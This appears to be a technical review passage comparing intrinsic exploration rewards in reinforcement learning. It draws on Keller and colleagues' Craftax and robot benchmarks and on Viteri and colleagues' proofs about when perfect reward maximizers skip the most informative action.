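Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even skills that perfectly maximize mutual information do not include the best policy for every possible task. However, they provide the best starting point for a task chosen to be as hard as possible, if the agent adapts in a particular way. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that mutual information mainly sorts behavior into skills, so something else has to produce the variety. Its method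 uses competitive games for this, while Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer relies on the task itself, learning skills while playing for points rather than in a separate phase beforehand.

Keller and colleagues' tests leave out much of the purpose of skill discovery, because the task policies could not use the skills themselves, only the experience the agent had collected while practising them. The researchers did this to treat all 24 rewards alike, and they suggest giving the world model access to the skills in future work.

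### Tests without further practice

In the first tests, the task policy trained entirely inside the world model built during exploration, with no practice in the real environment. The agents explored for a million steps, with readings from the simulated robot's joints as input. On 25 tasks, many of them matched an agent trained on the task reward. Ensemble disagreement, CIG and Never Give Up were among the best.

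Craftax-Classic was harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from screen images, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the robot tasks did no better than random exploration here. The simplest curiosity reward, the error in predicting the world model's own next state, did very well.

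Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of the game. Making a stone pickaxe requires several earlier steps in the right order, and the world model has to keep track of them. Images alone don't explain the drop, since a two-legged walker that explored from camera images could still learn tasks well.

The walker explored in an environment meant for standing and was then tested on standing, walking and running. With joint readings as input, a world model that didn't reconstruct its observations gave the best results. With images, reconstruction worked better for curiosity and entropy rewards, and competency rewards did much worse than either.

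Results were also uneven in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. An RND agent opened the microwave in every trial, but no agent with an intrinsic reward opened the hinged cabinet. Only a Proto-RL agent succeeded with the bottom burner, and it did so in 20% of trials.

### Tests after some practice

The researchers then trained the agents with the task reward. They kept each agent's world model and stored experience but replaced its task policy with an untrained one, so any advantage had to come from what the agent had learned about the world.

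After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax-Classic, the Never Give Up agent scored 15.8, and an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The game awards one point for each of its 22 achievements, with small adjustments for lost and recovered health (Matthews et al.), so the scores are about 72% and 27% of the maximum. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.22 times as many.

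This figure leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the Never Give Up agent used 5.5 million steps, so starting from scratch would have taken fewer steps for this one task. If the same world model were reused for several tasks and each took 2.61 million fewer steps, the reduction over two tasks would slightly exceed the steps used for exploration.

The ratio is also approximate because Keller and colleagues measured the score of 15.8 with the agent always choosing its most probable action, but the learning curve they compared it with came from an agent that sampled actions from its policy.

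Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because it tracks novelty both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime, which suits a game with long chains of achievements. However, their version trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and its episodic memory covers only those steps, too few to span most of an episode. The advantage may therefore come from something else, such as how it multiplies the two kinds of novelty.

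### Simple rewards and elaborate ones

Several of the rewards are more complex versions of others. The table compares them by how much exploration raised the score after practice, averaged over nine settings that combine three environments (the walker with joint readings, the walker with images, and Craftax-Classic) with the three kinds of world model. Each gain is a percentage of the score achieved by an agent trained on the task reward.

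| Simpler reward | Gain | More elaborate rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the world model's next state | 17.7% | ICM | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | MAX, another ensemble method | 18.0% |
| | | CIG | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
| APT, in a modified form | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

Among the curiosity rewards, added complexity helped only in Never Give Up. The world model already produces a good summary of each state, so ICM's separate features may be unnecessary. C-TeC's gain was low here, although it succeeded when Mohamed and colleagues tested it in Craftax-Classic. One possible reason is that C-TeC rewards unpredictable distant futures, and the imagined future here ended after 15 steps. CIG had its clearest lead over other methods in tests with added noise, but these settings had no added noise.

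Curiosity was the strongest family overall, although an entropy reward, Proto-RL, had the highest gain in the table. To compare families, Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. They averaged the ranks of each family's top four rewards, using the kind of world model that suited the family best. Curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

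Selecting the four best rewards from each family favors larger families. Curiosity had nine rewards and entropy had only four, so selection may account for part of the gap between them. It can't explain why competency came last, since that family had eleven.

More practice in imagination improved the image-based walker's results both before and after real practice, but it had mixed effects in Craftax-Classic. There, raising the number of imagined training updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's initial score but made it worse at learning from real practice afterwards. Raising the number to 500,000 didn't improve the initial score any further and harmed later learning even more. A policy trained for too long on an incomplete world model can become stuck in the parts of the game that the model already represents.

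### An alarm that may never ring

Trained agents rarely maximize their rewards perfectly, so a bad result could be due to the training rather than the reward. Viteri and colleagues remove this uncertainty by studying agents that do maximize their rewards perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes:

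- **Inspect:** The machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off its display.
- **Play:** The display stays on. At each look, it shows a digit that the agent chooses by pressing a button and a color chosen by a coin toss.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It also knows in advance how the display works, so it can't learn anything about the alarm by watching the display.

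To compare two policies, the researchers ask whether a program could turn the record collected by one policy into a convincing record of the other. The program can use random numbers, but it doesn't know whether or when the alarm will ring. Its error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and simulated records give to any event. Each possible alarm time, including never, is a separate world, and the program has to work in all of them:

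error = min over programs, max over worlds: distance(simulated record, real record)

If policy A can eventually reproduce policy B's records to any desired accuracy, but B can't do the same for A, then A has gathered strictly better evidence.

A program can use an inspecting agent's record to reproduce a playing agent's record by copying the alarm observations, following the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, and tossing coins for the colors. No program can do the reverse. After 1,000 silent steps, for example, a playing agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring at the next check or never. The program has to give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2, or 0.3 when s is 0.4.

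### Why several rewards favor playing

An agent that perfectly maximizes a count bonus, surprise or empowerment will skip inspection, as the table shows.

| Reward | After inspecting | While playing |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 100 steps | At most 20.4 | About 30 |
| Surprise at each look at the display | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, average per step | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

The count bonus treats each digit and color pair as one of four possible observations. After inspecting, the agent almost always sees the same blank reading, so its bonus shrinks quickly. An agent that plays spreads its observations over more of the four and gets a larger bonus for each one. Viteri and colleagues prove that every agent that maximizes this bonus skips inspection if it plans for at least 64 steps.

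Surprise does not distinguish the inspection report from a random picture. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode, and after that the playing agent gets another bit from every random color. This is a version of the noisy TV problem, and it persists however much weight the agent gives to the future.

The agent maximizing empowerment has a different reason not to inspect. It can choose the display's digit only while the display is on, and inspecting would take away that control.

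DIAYN can fail in a similar way, for example when an agent has two skills and three first actions. One action reveals an unknown fact, and the other two lead to places with fixed labels. The skills have to lead to different states, so at most one of them can read the fact. The skills can also go to one labeled place each and never read the fact. At best, the agent reads the fact in half of its runs.

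### When information gain fails

Information gain does better. An agent that maximizes it inspects the alarm whenever it plans for a fixed number of steps or discounts later rewards. But if the agent sums its rewards forever without discounting, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits in total, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The tie arises because a long silence is strong evidence that the alarm will never ring. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first check, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent checks, the probability that it will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. On average, a playing agent ends up almost as certain as one that inspected. It remains badly wrong only in worlds where the alarm rings very late.

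The case against playing thus depends partly on judging each policy by its worst world. Someone who cared about average error would find that waiting eventually gives nearly the same evidence, though more slowly. This objection doesn't apply to the DIAYN example or to the earlier three-state example with TEST and RANDOM, because each has only two worlds, and an agent that skips the informative action never gets another chance to tell them apart.

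Some rewards for changing beliefs have a separate flaw. Suppose an agent wants to know four random bits. The action FULL reveals all four at once, while PARTIAL reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Viteri and colleagues calculated four rewards for each action, all based on how the agent's probabilities for the 16 possible combinations change.

| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
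| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

Rewarding absolute change in probability is the simplest example of the problem. FULL raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, for a total change of 30/16. Each step of PARTIAL doubles the probability of half the remaining worlds and removes the other half, for a total change of 1. Three such steps earn 3, more than FULL earns, although the agent has learned less. Expected information gain and Brier rewards avoid this because their totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs.

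### When perfect maximizers explore well

Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy gathers strictly better evidence than another, it earns a higher total reward under both information gain and Brier rewards. This holds when the number of possible worlds, actions and observations is finite, the agent gives every world a nonzero probability, and rewards are added up without discounting.

When the number of possible worlds is finite, the average error limits the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability 1/16 and the average error is 0.001, the error in any one world is at most 0.016. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so the error for one delay can be large even when the average error is tiny. The guarantee also holds for some well-behaved infinite sets of worlds.

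Some environments have no ideal policy. For example, if an agent's first action can reveal only one of two unknown bits and the other is then lost, the agent must choose which to learn. The researchers also constructed a score that rises with every strict improvement in evidence, for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of how badly the agent's records reproduce each experiment in a long list of alternatives. No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, because doing so would solve the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops), so the score is a theoretical reference rather than a ready-made reward.

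### Twenty-two small sets of worlds

To test more practical versions, Viteri and colleagues built 22 sets of four or eight worlds, each world with two actions and two observations. The agents didn't have to learn the rules, so a computer could find good policies directly. The study compared five objectives with a baseline of random actions. One objective minimized the average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step experiments, and another minimized the largest error. The other three were information gain, the Brier reward and a count bonus.

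With three steps to gather evidence, the average-error policy had a smaller worst error on four-step experiments than the Brier policy in 18 sets, a larger one in two, and about the same in two. The researchers then compared it with a policy that minimized the worst error while keeping the Brier reward at least as high. This second policy did better in 15 sets and worse in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy's record could fully reproduce the other's, so most of these wins reflect different trade-offs.

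Another test checked whether longer records could reproduce, with an error of at most 0.02, all six three-step experiments chosen for each set.

| Objective | Sets passed with four steps | Sets passed with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average error | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest largest error | 4 | 16 |

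The count bonus did only slightly better than acting at random, which fits the alarm result. The two objectives built to reduce error did best with five steps but not with four. Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, and in an earlier test on ten sets, a similar objective never beat the Brier reward. The study therefore doesn't identify a generally better reward.

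### Why a flawed reward can still train a good agent

Prediction error did well in Keller and colleagues' Craftax tests, yet Viteri and colleagues prove that perfectly maximizing a closely related reward can make an agent miss the most informative action. Both results can be true because the proof concerns one run of a finished policy that can never undo its first choice, while Keller and colleagues' agents restarted many times. Their world models learned from everything the agents tried, including actions that a perfect maximizer would avoid. In the alarm environment, an agent in training might inspect by accident in an early run and learn from that.

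We can't tell from the proof how often a game will present such a choice, or from the Craftax scores what the agents would do if they maximized their rewards perfectly. Information gain has stronger theoretical guarantees, but trained agents can only approximate it. Ensemble disagreement, one such approximation, did well on the robot tasks but was not the best in Craftax, possibly because of the approximation, the world model or the short imagined sequences.

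The studies also disagree about what makes experience useful. Keller and colleagues count only what helps an agent earn a particular task reward. Viteri and colleagues count any evidence about the world, even if no task requires it, and don't count control at all. If the task were to show a certain digit on the machine's display, the agent that inspected would fail because its display is off, while the agent that maximized empowerment could do it with one button press.
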